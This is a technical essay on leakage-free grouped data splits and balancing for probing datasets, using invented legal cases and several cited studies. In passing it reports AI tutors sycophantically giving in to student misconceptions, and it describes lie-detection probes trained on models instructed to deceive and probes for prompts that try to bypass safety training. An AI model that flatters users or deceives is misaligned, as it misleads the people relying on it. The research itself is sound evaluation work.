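In *Authority-Preserving Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Assistants*, Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked for near-duplicates among 25,331 photographs of skin lesions by comparing 64-bit fingerprints that summarise each image's visual pattern. Requiring identical fingerprints gave 95 groups containing 191 images. Allowing up to four bits to differ gave 594 groups containing 1,777 images, and 122 of these groups had members in more than one part of the split. They enforced only the strict rule, because the looser one also joined distinct lesions that looked alike. They didn't test whether excluding the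 594 groups would change their results, so it is unclear how many of the 122 represent real leakage.

A single false link can merge two unrelated components. If it joins the privacy component of 20 legal cases to a contract component of six, 120 unrelated pairs end up in the same component. A missed link inside a component of twelve does no harm if other links still connect its members. The components are therefore sensitive to a threshold that is slightly too loose, and a researcher with a few hundred items has time to read the pairs near the threshold before setting it.

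### When the recorded unit is too narrow

Grouping rows by recorded identifier requires no similarity threshold, but it may separate rows that belong together. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge whether a formal version of a problem matches the original. None of the identifiers in their 950 evaluation rows occurred in training. After normalising the text, however, they found that 298 of the rows had problem statements that also appeared in training under different identifiers. The model's AUROC was 0.961 on all rows and 0.955 on the 652 rows with new statements. The overlap seems to have mattered little, though the two scores cover different sets of problems.

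Templates can also be too narrow a unit for splitting data. GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns school mathematics questions into templates with variable names and numbers, has 250 templates made from 100 original questions. Each question has a template at two difficulty levels, and half have one at a third. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used a pilot sample to estimate how strongly a model's results on problems from the same template correlate, then checked the resulting predictions on held-out templates. Qiu first split the templates separately within each difficulty level. No template was in both samples, but 28 to 37 of the original questions were, out of roughly 35 in the pilot.

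Qiu then repeated the analysis with all templates of an original question on the same side of the split. For the model's success rate on a single attempt, the estimated correlation barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.74. For success in at least one of 16 attempts, it fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Leakage may not explain the whole fall, because the first pilot covered about 35 distinct questions and the second only 15. A larger pilot of 24 questions, still split by original question, gave 0.42 again. The study was about the precision of benchmark scores and trained no probes, but a probing dataset made from the same templates would have the same overlap.

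A similarity test can miss many related records when a dataset contains automatic rewrites, as in the posts that Boulila and colleagues studied. The full dataset has 149,195 original posts and 113,081 altered copies, which were added to enlarge the smaller classes. The copies have some words replaced with synonyms and others deleted. In a random split, MinHash matched 29.1% of test records to training records. When Boulila and colleagues grouped each original post with all its altered copies, they found that 50.2% of test records had a relative in training. Even with the MinHash matches removed, 30.0% of the remaining test records had such a relative. This fits the calculation above, in which a few changed words are enough to bring a copy below the threshold.

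The dataset didn't record which post each copy came from, so Boulila and colleagues assigned each copy to the original in its class with the most similar vocabulary. Their similarity measure gives more weight to rare words and ignores word order. Some assignments may be wrong where several originals are nearly identical. Almost every test record about anxiety, depression or schizophrenia had a relative in the training set, while none about suicidal thoughts did, because that class contained no altered copies.

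Every copy has the same label as its original, so this kind of leakage should raise a classifier's score. Boulila and colleagues cite a related study by Hammad and Rababah, who first cut posts into segments and duplicated examples from small classes before splitting the data. When they instead split by original post and duplicated only training examples, macro-F1, which weights each class equally, fell from about 0.96 to 0.67. This drop is the combined effect of both changes.

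*Revealing Data Leakage in Protein Interaction Benchmarks* (2024) compares units for splitting data more systematically, using five samples of about 50,000 protein interactions. For each way of splitting them, it reports how many test interactions have a near-duplicate in training, judged by the three-dimensional shape of the surfaces where the proteins meet.

| How the split assigned interactions | Test interactions with a near-duplicate in training |
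|---|---|
| By the identifier of each interaction | 86% |
| By database entry | 65% |
| By date, with the newest entries in the test set | 61% |
| By groups connected through similar protein sequences or shared interactions | 30% |

Even the last method, which combines two relations, leaves many near-duplicates across the split. One pair of protein complexes had only 26.5% sequence similarity but almost the same contact surface. When a smaller dataset was split by interaction identifier, 56% of test interactions had near-duplicates in the training set. Splitting it by categories supplied by the dataset's makers left none that the study's method could detect. One interaction in that dataset appears under ten entry codes because each entry describes a slightly different mutant.

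Grouping the legal cases by docket number would be the equivalent mistake. An appeal may have a different number from the original trial but repeat the same facts, sometimes with the opposite outcome. The researcher needs to link both texts to the underlying dispute, which may require reading them.

### How separate relations chain together

Adding relations closes these gaps, but a path can alternate between relations, as in the six-item example, so the resulting components can be far larger than those of any single relation. Researchers can't measure this by the number of components alone, because a dataset could have hundreds of tiny components and one that holds nearly all the items.

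The effective number of components accounts for size. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the components' shares of all items, it is

effective number = 1 / Σⱼ pⱼ²

The effective number of components equals the actual number when all components are the same size. The 240 legal cases form 40 components, with an effective number of 33.9. If one standard phrase linked all 15 contract components into a single component of 90 cases, the actual number would fall only to 26, but the effective number would fall to 6.2.

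Zheng and Xu measured chaining in six collections of instructions and procedures. They linked passages with identical or nearly identical wording, and also linked passages from the same document. They calculated the components for each type of link separately and then for both together.

| Corpus | Largest component, wording alone | Largest component, document alone | Largest component, both | Effective number, document alone | Effective number, both |
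|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% | 325 | 1.02 |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.17% | 0.06% | 41.6% | 10,209 | 5.8 |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.79% | 0.26% | 13.8% | 6,015 | 52 |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 1.9% | 0.15% | 10.6% | 789 | 75 |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.54% | 0.92% | 10.4% | 226 | 49 |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.20% | 0.39% | 1.5% | 360 | 267 |

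In Doc2Dial, either relation alone leaves hundreds of effective components, but applying both puts almost every passage into a single component. The documents average 65 passages each, and one shared passage joins two whole documents. MyFixit has 5,375 components when both relations apply, but the effective number of components is only 5.8 because one component holds 41.6% of the passages.

The other four corpora don't collapse by the audit's criteria, although some lose most of their effective components. WIQA changes least. It has only 63 links between passages with similar wording, so few paths lead from one document to another. Zheng and Xu knew about the collapse in MyFixit before choosing the other five corpora, so two out of six is not an estimate of how common collapse is. None of the six is a probing dataset.

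Wording links between documents numbered at least 107 per document in both collapsing corpora and at most 21 in the other four. But the average number of links of all kinds per passage separated the two groups just as well, so Zheng and Xu could not attribute the collapse specifically to links between documents.

A single large group can also dominate a raw count of links. The largest group of similar passages in Human Know-How has about 634 members. If each came from a different article and every pair counted as a link, this group would contribute about 20 links per article, nearly all of the corpus average of 21. But it could join at most 634 of the 9,967 articles. Running union-find and measuring the components is therefore more informative than counting links.

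Zheng and Xu credit Güvenilir and Doğan with demonstrating the same problem earlier. Güvenilir and Doğan combined several relations in data on which drugs act on which proteins, and found a giant component that prevented them from splitting by whole components. They therefore deleted some of the data and divided the rest into communities, which are groups with many internal links.

*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (Grynets, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) studies a language-model agent that converts database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The dataset has 1,833 pairs of an Oracle snippet and a related PostgreSQL example, called the target. Many pairs share a target, and grouping by target gives 664 components, the largest with 2.8% of the pairs. Grouping by both target and documentation family causes a similar collapse, joining 1,754 pairs, or 96%, into one component.

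### What each repair leaves behind

The simplest fix is to drop a relation. Grynets and colleagues kept pairs with the same target together but let documentation families appear on both sides of the split, so 88 of the 113 families in the test set also occurred in training. The score from such a split applies to new targets, mostly within families seen in training.

They had good reason to keep the target relation. In their original split, 72% of test pairs shared a target with a training pair. Their leakage checks did not detect this overlap because they compared only Oracle sources and pair identifiers. A program that found the most similar Oracle snippet in training and copied its target scored 0.222 for agreement with the correct target, on a scale from 0 to 1, which was higher than every language-model system in the study. When pairs with the same target were kept in the same split,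 the program scored 0.119, while copying a random target scored 0.078. The remaining advantage comes from topic similarity, and shared documentation families may contribute to it.

If a researcher has to drop a relation, the safest choice is one that forms large groups with evenly mixed labels, because related examples distort the probe's score least in such groups. The researcher can then no longer claim that the probe works on new groups of that kind.

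Raising the similarity threshold removes weaker links, so pairs whose similarity falls between the old and new thresholds can end up on opposite sides of the split. This repair makes sense if reading those pairs shows that most are false links. It won't break up the giant component if identical passages hold it together, because any threshold that catches duplicates will still link the documents that share those passages.

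Deleting the items that connect otherwise separate groups works well when there are few such items. Suppose each of 40 cases follows one of six templates, and five cases also have a second version in another template. Those five extra items can join all six template groups into one component. Deleting them restores the six components and leaves 40 of the 45 items. In a densely connected dataset, the researcher might have to delete a large share of the items.

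Several tools for biochemical data automatically search for a good split. *Refnd* (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) describes Lo-Hi as solving a balanced vertex cut problem, that is, finding a small set of items whose removal leaves separate parts of similar size. DataSAIL treats splitting as a combinatorial optimisation problem and searches the possible assignments for a good one. GraphPart uses a restricted form of single-linkage clustering, a method that joins two groups when any member of one is close enough to a member of the other.

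Refnd links every pair of items whose distance is below a threshold, then uses the Leiden algorithm to divide large components into communities with many links inside and few to the outside. Each community goes entirely into training or testing. Some links between communities will still cross the split, so an optional final step deletes every training item that has a link to a test item.

Lavertu and colleagues tested this method on 11,059 antimicrobial peptides, which are short chains of amino acids that kill microbes or slow their growth. Refnd gave lower scores than both a random split and a split by clusters of similar sequences. This is consistent with less leakage but doesn't prove it, because deleting training data can also make predictions worse.

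| Repair | Relatives that may still cross the split | Items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a relation | Any pair that only the dropped relation connects | None |
| Raise the threshold | Pairs between the old and new thresholds | None |
| Delete connecting items | Pairs connected only through deleted items | The connecting items |
| Split by community | Linked pairs in different communities | None |
| Split by community and delete linked training items | Pairs connected only through deleted items | Training items linked to test items |

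Two items connected only through a deleted item may still need to stay on the same side of the split. If item 1 shares a case with item 2, and item 2 shares a template with item 3, items 1 and 3 may have nothing in common, in which case they can safely be separated once item 2 is deleted. But if items 1 and 3 are both rewrites of item 2, they are still near-duplicates after its deletion, and a similarity test may have linked each of them to item 2 without linking them to each other. The researcher should therefore record their common origin as a separate relation before deleting anything.

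### Cases crossed with templates

Deletion discards many items when every case appears in every template. A second invented dataset has 40 legal disputes, each written in six templates, for a total of 240 items. Grouping by case gives 40 components of six items, and grouping by template gives six components of 40. Grouping by both puts the whole dataset in one component, because any two items that don't share a case or template are linked through a third that shares its case with one and its template with the other.

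The researcher can hold out 8 cases and 2 templates to test the probe on items whose case and template are both new. This divides the items into four blocks.

| | 4 training templates | 2 held-out templates |
|---|---|---|
| 32 training cases | 128 items for training | 64 items discarded |
| 8 held-out cases | 32 items discarded | 16 items for testing |

No test item shares a case or a template with a training item, but the split discards 96 items, or 40% of the dataset. If the researcher holds out a fraction *a* of the cases and a fraction *b* of the templates, the test set contains *ab* of all items and the training set contains (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Holding out half of each gives 60 test items and 60 training items, and discards the other 120.

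The discarded blocks can still be useful if the researcher reports their scores separately. The 32 items from held-out cases measure performance on new cases in familiar templates. The 64 items in held-out templates measure performance on familiar cases in new templates, and each has four relatives in training with the same label. A high score on the 64 items and a low score on the 32 would suggest that the probe relies on cases it was trained on. Mishra and colleagues' medical data allowed this kind of comparison because every fact appears in several writing styles.

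A researcher who wants a test prediction for every item can divide the cases into five groups of eight and the templates into three groups of two, then train a separate probe for each of the 15 combinations. Each probe trains on 128 items, and together the probes test all 240 items once. This uses more of the data, but the predictions still come from only 40 cases and six templates, so evidence about new templates remains limited.

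Splitting by case alone may be enough here if the label depends only on the case. Every template contains the same 40 cases with the same labels, so recognising the template doesn't help the probe predict the label. Holding out 8 cases in all six templates gives 192 training items and 48 test items, without discarding any. The score applies to new cases in these six templates, and the probe could still do worse on a seventh template.

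## When whole components can be balanced across issue families

The 40 disputes in six templates were easy to split by case because every component had six items in the same six templates. The 240 legal cases are harder to split. Their components vary in size, privacy has only three components, and tax has only two, each with a single label. A researcher who wants 20% of every area of law in the test set can move only whole components, and in some areas no combination of them gets close to 20%.

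### The balancing problem

A cell is the set of items in one issue family that have the same label. The legal cases fall into ten cells, such as positive contract cases and negative tax cases. A split is feasible if it keeps every component whole and each cell's count in each fold is within a stated tolerance of its target. A single train/test split has two folds with unequal targets, such as 80% and 20%.

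Let n_jc be the number of items that component j has in cell c, N_c the total for the cell, q_k the share of the data intended for fold k, and d_c the tolerance in items. The variable x_jk is 1 if component j goes to fold k and 0 otherwise. The researcher needs values that satisfy

```
x_jk is 0 or 1                                   for every component j and fold k
Σ_k x_jk = 1                                     for every component j
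q_k·N_c − d_c ≤ Σ_j n_jc·x_jk ≤ q_k·N_c + d_c    for every cell c and fold k
```

The first two lines put each component in exactly one fold, and the third keeps the counts near their targets. Together they form an integer program, a set of linear conditions on whole-number variables. Given enough time, a solver either finds a split that meets the conditions or proves that none exists. It can also search for the smallest tolerance that any split can meet.

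Baygin and colleagues set the tolerance on shares instead of counts, so a class's share of a fold may differ from its share of the whole dataset by at most δ. Multiplying by the fold's size makes this condition linear too, so it fits the same program. However, the condition allows folds of very different sizes as long as their composition is similar.

The general problem is hard because it includes, as a special case, the number-partition problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be divided into two sets with the same sum. Each number on the list becomes a component with that many items, all from one family and with one label. This dataset can be split exactly in half if and only if the numbers can be partitioned. Number partition is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with the length of the input.

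Probing datasets are usually small enough that this doesn't matter. For one cell, the researcher can list every total that whole components can produce. The privacy components contain 20, five and five cases, so the possible totals are 0, 5, 10, 20, 25 and 30. A 20% test share would be six of the 30 privacy cases, and the nearest possible total is five.

The 40 legal components allow about 1.1 trillion different train/test splits. But each component belongs to only one family, so the researcher can choose a split for each family separately. That leaves 32,768 splits to consider for contract, 4,096 for injury, 256 for employment, eight for privacy and four for tax, or 37,132 in all.

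### Two necessary conditions

For every fold to contain a given cell, that cell must appear in at least as many components as there are folds. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about classes, noting that once the data are grouped, the number of groups that contain a class matters, not the number of rows. The 12 positive tax cases all come from one component, so they can appear in only one fold.

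The second condition is that no component's count in a cell exceeds the largest allowance of any fold for that cell, because each component must fit whole in one fold. With K equal folds, that allowance is N_c/K + d_c. In an 80/20 split, a large component may still fit in the training set.

The first condition is not sufficient. Privacy has three components, enough for three folds, but an even division would put ten cases in each fold and one component has 20. The two conditions together are not sufficient either. Employment has eight components of five cases each, which meets both conditions for five folds with a target of eight cases per fold. But because components stay whole, each fold must hold a multiple of five cases, so none can hold exactly eight.

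The table gives the most even division of each family into five folds, ignoring labels.

| Issue family | Target per fold | Most even counts | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 18 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 0 |
| Injury | 12 | 15, 15, 10, 10, 10 | 3 |
| Employment | 8 | 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 3 |
| Privacy | 6 | 20, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 14 |
| Tax | 4 | 12, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |

The privacy cases don't divide well into five folds, but a single 80/20 split works well for them. The 20-case component goes to training, and the test set gets five cases instead of six.

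For one cell and a single split, suppose the researcher moves components into the test set one at a time until it contains the whole cell. The count rises from zero to N_c in steps no larger than the largest component, so at some point it is within half that component's size of the target. This guarantee is useful only if half the largest component is small compared with the target. For the positive tax cases, half the largest component is six cases and the target is 2.4, so a test set with no positive tax cases satisfies the guarantee. The researcher therefore needs to set a tolerance smaller than the target or also require a minimum count.

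### When a component covers several families

Balancing each family separately doesn't work if a component contains items from more than one family. For example, one dispute over a dismissal could produce an employment item about the dismissal and a privacy item about the employer's monitoring of emails. Moving that component between train and test changes the counts for both families.

Take three components with two items each:

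| Component | Employment | Privacy | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each family has two items, one in each of two components, so both necessary conditions hold for two equal folds. Halving employment requires separating components 1 and 3, halving privacy requires separating 1 and 2, and halving contract requires separating 2 and 3. But with only two folds, two of the three components must share a fold, so the researcher can halve any two families but not all three.

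Putting half of every component in each fold would meet all the targets, so the only obstacle is that components must stay whole. Having many components helps. If components may be cut, linear programming theory guarantees an exact train/test split that cuts at most as many components as there are cells. In the example above, that limit allows all three components to be cut. With 300 components and ten cells, at least 290 stay whole, and moving each of the other ten entirely to one side changes the counts by less than the number of items in those ten.

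### The tax cases

A 20% test share calls for four of the 20 tax cases. The two components allow four choices.

| Tax components in the test set | Test: positive, negative | Training: positive, negative |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 12, 8 |
| The component of 8 | 0, 8 | 12, 0 |
| The component of 12 | 12, 0 | 0, 8 |
| Both | 12, 8 | 0, 0 |

The test set can hold 0, 8, 12 or 20 tax cases, none of which is close to four. If it holds one tax component, all its tax cases have a label that no tax case in training has. Tax has two components, enough to put one on each side of the split, so counting components by family would miss this problem. It shows up when they are counted by cell, because each tax cell has only one component.

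Checking only the total size of the test set can also miss the problem. A test set of 18 contract, 15 injury, 10 employment and 5 privacy cases has exactly 48 cases, or 20% of the dataset, but no tax cases.

### What splitting tools do when balance is impossible

Most splitting tools build a split step by step and return whatever split results. *StratifiedGroupKFold*, from the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, is designed to preserve class percentages while keeping groups whole. It accepts only one binary or multiclass label per item, so a researcher who wants to balance families and labels together has to enter the ten family-label cells as ten classes.

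The code, in a copy of the library hosted on GitVerse, counts the items of each class in each group. It then places the groups one at a time, from the most uneven counts to the least, as measured by standard deviation. For each group, it tries every fold and calculates how much each class's share would vary between folds. It chooses the fold with the lowest average variation, breaks ties in favour of the fold with fewer items, and never moves a group after placing it.

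The tool stops with an error if there are more folds than groups, or more folds than items in every class. It warns if the smallest class has fewer items than there are folds. It doesn't check how many groups contain a class or how well balanced the folds are. For the 240 legal cases and five folds, the smallest cell could easily be the eight negative tax cases. Eight is more than five, so the tool would give no warning, even though those cases can appear in only one fold.

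The documentation explains that stratification may be impossible when a few groups contain many items, and that the result will then resemble that of GroupKFold, a simpler tool that ignores labels. But a good split may exist even when the result is poor. For example, one component might have four positive and four negative items, two components two positive items each, and two others two negative items each. Putting the component of eight in one fold and the rest in the other gives each fold four items of each label.

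The tool doesn't produce this split. The component of eight has equal label counts, so the standard deviation of those counts is zero and the tool assigns it last. By then, the tool has divided the small components evenly, with two positive and two negative items in each fold. Adding the last component gives one fold six of each label and leaves the other with two of each. Changing the random seed doesn't help, because shuffling only changes the order of components with the same standard deviation.

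Using cells from several families as classes reduces this problem. With ten classes, the component of eight has zeros in the eight cells of the other families, which raises its standard deviation to 1.6, compared with 0.6 for a component of two, so the component of eight would come first. The step-by-step method can still miss an exact split. If the positive items of a family come in components of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the tool separates the two components of three and ends with counts of seven and five, although putting them together would have given six and six.

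An example in the tool's documentation shows why the choice between counts and shares matters. It divides 17 items, six of them positive, from eight groups into three folds. The folds contain 3, 2 and 1 positive items and 3, 4 and 4 negative ones, so the positive share ranges from 20% to 50%. Another assignment of the same groups would give 3 positive and 6 negative items, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2. This would keep the positive share between 33% and 40%, but the folds would have 9, 5 and 3 items. The tool's folds are better if the researcher wants similar sizes, while the alternative is better under the condition that Baygin and colleagues use.

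scikit-learn also notes that stratifying by label solves an engineering problem rather than a statistical one. Stratification can prevent a fold with no positive items, for which AUROC is undefined, but it doesn't add independent components.

Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas (2011) designed iterative stratification for items with several labels. It takes the label with the fewest unassigned items, gives each of those items to the fold furthest below its target for that label, and then repeats this with the next rarest label. The original method assigns single items, but a researcher can apply the same rule to whole components and count the items in each cell.

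For an 80/20 split of the legal cases, this version might begin with the eight negative tax cases. The targets are 6.4 cases for training and 1.6 for the test set, so the component goes to training. The positive tax cases follow for the same reason, leaving the test set with no tax cases. The method doesn't detect that the targets are impossible, so any warning has to come from the software that implements it.

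A simpler approach places the largest components first. The task in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) is to decide whether two supplier records belong to the same group of companies. Gupta joins families that share an entity or a normalised name into components, then assigns each whole component to the part of the split that is furthest below its target. The three parts contain 8,229, 2,744 and 2,743 positive pairs, almost exactly 60%, 20% and 20%. The program stops if a family, entity, name or pair appears in more than one part. The assignment rule balances only the number of positive pairs, not the benchmark's three levels of difficulty, which depend on how similar the company names are.

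The same rule would work badly for the legal cases. The test set would be nearly the right size but would contain no contract or tax cases, even though contract is the easiest family to balance. The targets are 192 training cases and 48 test cases. The 20-case privacy component, both tax components and all 15 contract components go to training, because training is still further from its target at every step. The five-case components then alternate between the two sides, and the test set ends with 50 cases.

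Assigning the largest components first can also make the training and test sets differ in component size. If Gupta measured the deficit in links, every component went to training until training had about 40% of all the links, so the largest corporate families are all in training.

| Method | What it places first | What it tries to balance | What happens if balance is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
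| StratifiedGroupKFold | Groups with the most uneven class counts | The share of each class in each fold | Returns folds, with a warning only if a class has fewer items than folds |
| Iterative stratification | Items with the rarest label | The count of each label | Returns folds |
| Largest first, as in Gupta | The largest components | Total size | Returns a split, and stops only for leakage |
| Integer program | All components together | Every cell the researcher specifies | Reports that no split exists |

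### A design that balances and one that does not

Researchers who write their own items can make balancing easy from the start. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) test whether language-model tutors keep correcting a student's misconception when the student presses them to agree. They wrote 60 "trap families" for each of six school subjects. Each family is a component built around one misconception. Its nine versions combine three levels of student confidence with three kinds of pressure.

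Kasneci and Kasneci assigned 30% of the 60 trap families in each subject to development and the rest to testing. Each subject therefore has 18 development families (162 items) and 42 test families (378 items). Every family contains each combination of confidence and pressure once, so keeping families whole balances those variables automatically. Finding this split requires no search because all components have the same size, each belongs to one subject, and 30% of 60 is a whole number.

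The design balances only what was known in advance. If a researcher trained a probe to predict whether the tutor gives in, the label would depend on the tutor's answers. The two tutors gave in about 14% of the time, and within each subject these failures were concentrated in a few trap families. The positive items in a subject could therefore come from only a few of its 60 components.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) describes a less successful split. Lee built 400 tasks for a system that answers business questions from a database and divided them into 240 for development, 80 for validation and 80 for testing, keeping each template family within a single part. Some tasks are deliberately ambiguous, either because a phrase matches two defined metrics or because it refers to an undefined concept. All the families of the first kind went to development and validation, and both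 families of the second kind went to the test set.

All 16 ambiguous tasks in the test set come from two e-commerce templates, and none tests the system's main method of detecting ambiguity, which looks for phrases with two defined meanings. You would not see this gap by counting tasks per category. Lee disclosed the problem and chose not to change the split after freezing it.

This failure was probably avoidable. Two families can't cover all three parts of the data, but they can cover two. The development set alone had six ambiguous families, so swapping one of these for a test family should have put both kinds of ambiguity in the test set. Researchers have to define issue families finely enough to separate the cases that matter for the claim, but each finer division leaves fewer components per cell.

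### Mixed labels and classes with a single source

Labels are easier to balance when each component contains both. StratifiedGroupKFold counts the labels within each group and doesn't require a group to have only one label, according to the GitHub pull request that added it. If every component has the same proportion of positive items, any choice of whole components preserves that proportion. Contrast pairs are the simplest example, since each pair contributes one item of each label.

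In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) use a dataset with this kind of structure to train lie-detection probes on four language models. Each model has about 450 statements, with 6 to 12 transcripts per statement. In each transcript, the model either judges the statement truthfully or follows an instruction to deceive. They put 70% of the statements in the training set and 30% in the test set. A reply counts as a lie only if the model otherwise answers that statement correctly, so most statements with lies should have honest replies too.

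With this many components, a random grouped split usually comes close to balance. Suppose M components have equal sizes, and the positive share varies between them with standard deviation σ. If m of them go to the test set at random, the test set's positive share has standard deviation

σ · √((M − m) / (m(M − 1)))

With M = 450 and m = 135, this is 1.4 percentage points for σ = 0.2. Even if half of the components were entirely positive and half entirely negative, so that σ = 0.5, it would be only 3.6 points. With 40 components and eight in the test set, it would be 16 points for σ = 0.5.

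In a small family, components that each contain both labels don't guarantee a balanced split. If a family has only two components, and one has five positive items and one negative while the other has the reverse, the researcher can divide the family into equal halves, but each half will lean heavily towards one label.

At the opposite extreme, every item of a class comes from one source. In *Beyond Row-Level Prediction*, Younes, Ghoorchian and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on table embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole table. They sampled ten partial views from each of 100 source tables and labelled the views in several ways, from the broad type of data to the identity of the source table. Where possible, they kept all views of a table in one fold and stratified by label. They also added two rules that StratifiedGroupKFold lacks: they limited the number of folds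 by the number of source tables per class, and they scored a fold only if every class in its test set also occurred in training.

When the label is the identity of the source table, each component is its own class. Withholding a component removes its class from training, so the probe can't learn to predict it. Younes and colleagues therefore let views of the same table appear in both the training and test sets, and interpreted the score as a measure of how well the probe recognises known tables, a task that requires shared content.

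Two other label types had too few source tables per class to produce any usable fold, so Younes and colleagues stratified them without grouping. One of these, used for the real data, combines benchmark and dataset names, so it nearly identifies the source table. They averaged the probe scores over all labels except source identity and described the average as covering only source-disjoint labels. However, in both the synthetic and the real data, that average includes a label that was split without grouping.

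This could matter for comparisons between embeddings. On a synthetic label that allowed both kinds of split, one text-based embedding's accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.63 when views of each table stayed together. Younes and colleagues could not measure the corresponding drop for the two labels without usable folds.

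## Why unbalanced splits give unstable probe results

A test set of 48 legal cases made of whole components can contain zero, eight, twelve or all twenty of the tax cases. Rerunning a splitting tool with a new random seed may change that number, and the probe's score can then change by several points. The score can change because the test set has a different mix of issue families, too few independent components or only one of the labels, or because the training set lacks a family or cell that the test set contains. The calculations below treat each of these four causes separately for the invented legal cases. Studies of real probes provide evidence on single causes, but none varies issue-family balance while keeping components whole.

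### A different mix of families

Suppose a probe correctly classifies 55% of tax cases and 90% of other cases. Its expected accuracy on 48 cases depends on how many of them are about tax.

| Tax cases among 48 | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 |
| 4 (the proportional share, which whole components can't produce) | 0.871 |
| 8 | 0.842 |
| 12 | 0.813 |

The probe is the same in every row. In general, if family f makes up a share w_f of the test set and the probe's accuracy on it is a_f, then

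expected accuracy = Σ_f w_f·a_f

The mix of issue families in a test set doesn't affect overall accuracy if the probe is equally accurate on every family. The mix matters most when a family on which the probe is less accurate appears in some test sets but not others.

An unbalanced split can also reverse a comparison between layers. If a probe on another layer has an accuracy of 0.87 on non-tax cases and 0.80 on tax cases, it scores lower than the first probe on a test set without tax cases (0.87 against 0.90) and higher on one with twelve (0.85 against 0.81).

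A researcher can correct for the mix by weighting each family's accuracy by its share of the whole dataset. For the first probe, this gives 220/240 × 0.90 + 20/240 × 0.55 = 0.871, whether the test set has eight tax cases or twelve. This doesn't work if the test set has no tax cases, because there is no tax accuracy to weight.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) report enough detail to repeat the calculation with real activations. They combined 29 public datasets into 168,440 texts and trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish malicious prompts, such as attempts to bypass a model's safety training, from benign ones. In one experiment they withheld each dataset in turn, trained on the other 28, and scored the withheld one. Their basic linear probe classified 77.5% of all texts correctly, but only 7.3% and 0.4% in two datasets of benign tool-use requests. Those two datasets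 hold 4.5% of the texts, and leaving them out of the average would raise the accuracy to 80.9% without changing any prediction.

### Few independent components

Even with the right mix, a score from a few components is imprecise. Let zᵢ be 1 if the probe is right on test item i and 0 otherwise, and let a be the expected accuracy. Each zᵢ then has variance a(1 − a). Suppose the n test items come in components of m items each, and that the zᵢ of any two items have correlation ρ if the items share a component and 0 if they don't.

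The accuracy is the average of the zᵢ, so its variance is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances. Each item also has m − 1 relatives, which adds n(m − 1) covariances of size ρ·a(1 − a):

```
variance = (1/n²) · [n·a(1 − a) + n(m − 1)·ρ·a(1 − a)]
         = [a(1 − a)/n] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]
```

Statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size used earlier for the EEG recordings.

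For 48 items in components of six, with a within-component correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, so the test set gives about as much information as 14 independent items. At an accuracy of 0.80, the standard error rises from 0.058 to 0.108. A rough 95% interval is 0.80 ± 0.21, so another test set of the same kind could easily give 0.70 or 0.90.

The ρ in this formula describes the correlation between the probe's errors, which may be much less correlated than the activations or the labels. A researcher can estimate the design effect from the probe's predictions by multiplying the variance of the component accuracies by m and dividing by a(1 − a). Baygin and colleagues constructed a teaching example in which a classifier is tested on 30 new people with 20 EEG epochs each. Its accuracy averages 71.0%, with a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points between people. Independent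 errors would give a standard deviation of 10.1 points, so the design effect is only about 1.2. Their separate illustration with ρ = 0.6 implies a design effect of 12.4. An estimate from eight components would be very rough, but it would be based on the correlation between the probe's errors.

When components differ in size, the design effect becomes

1 + (Σⱼ mⱼ²/n − 1)ρ

where mⱼ is the number of test items in component j. Take a test set of 48 legal cases that includes the privacy component of 20, three components of six and two of five. With ρ = 0.5, it is worth 7.6 independent items, and the standard error at 0.80 is 0.145. With ρ = 1, the effective sample size is exactly the effective number of components, here 4.1.

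The same calculation for all 20 tax cases, at an accuracy of 55%, gives a standard error of 0.27. A researcher who observed 55% accuracy on tax would therefore have little evidence that the probe is worse there than elsewhere.

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited classifiers that judge whether a scenario violates a written rule, and reported scores from very small test sets. Their probe's direction is the average activation of compliant texts minus that of violating texts, and a new text's score is the projection of its activation onto that direction. They fitted and tested the probe separately in 20 regulatory domains. They later found that 68% of test cases shared a source rule with a training case, so they rescored the probe on only the test cases with new rules.

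Across the 19 domains where this was possible, mean AUROC was 0.962 on the restricted test sets and 0.956 on the full ones. The paper doesn't label the two means, but the full-set scores it gives elsewhere imply 0.956 for those domains. The training sets stayed the same, so training coverage can't explain any difference.

Individual domains were much less steady:

| Domain | Test cases left | Full AUROC | Restricted AUROC |
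|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational rights | 31 of 200 | 0.909 | 0.731 |
| GDPR | 97 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.880 |
| Eight other domains | At most 30 each | 0.92 or more | 1.0 in every one |
| Discrimination in education | 1 | 0.875 | Undefined |

Of the 31 remaining cases on foundational rights, 18 are violations and 13 are compliant. If the cases are independent, a standard approximation gives the restricted AUROC a standard error of 0.09 and an interval of about 0.55 to 0.91. This result is also the worst of 19, and the worst of many noisy results tends to look bad partly by chance. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the fall to the small number of cases and a signal that was already fairly weak in that domain. This is plausible, but 31 cases are too few to rule out that the probe depends on familiar rules there.

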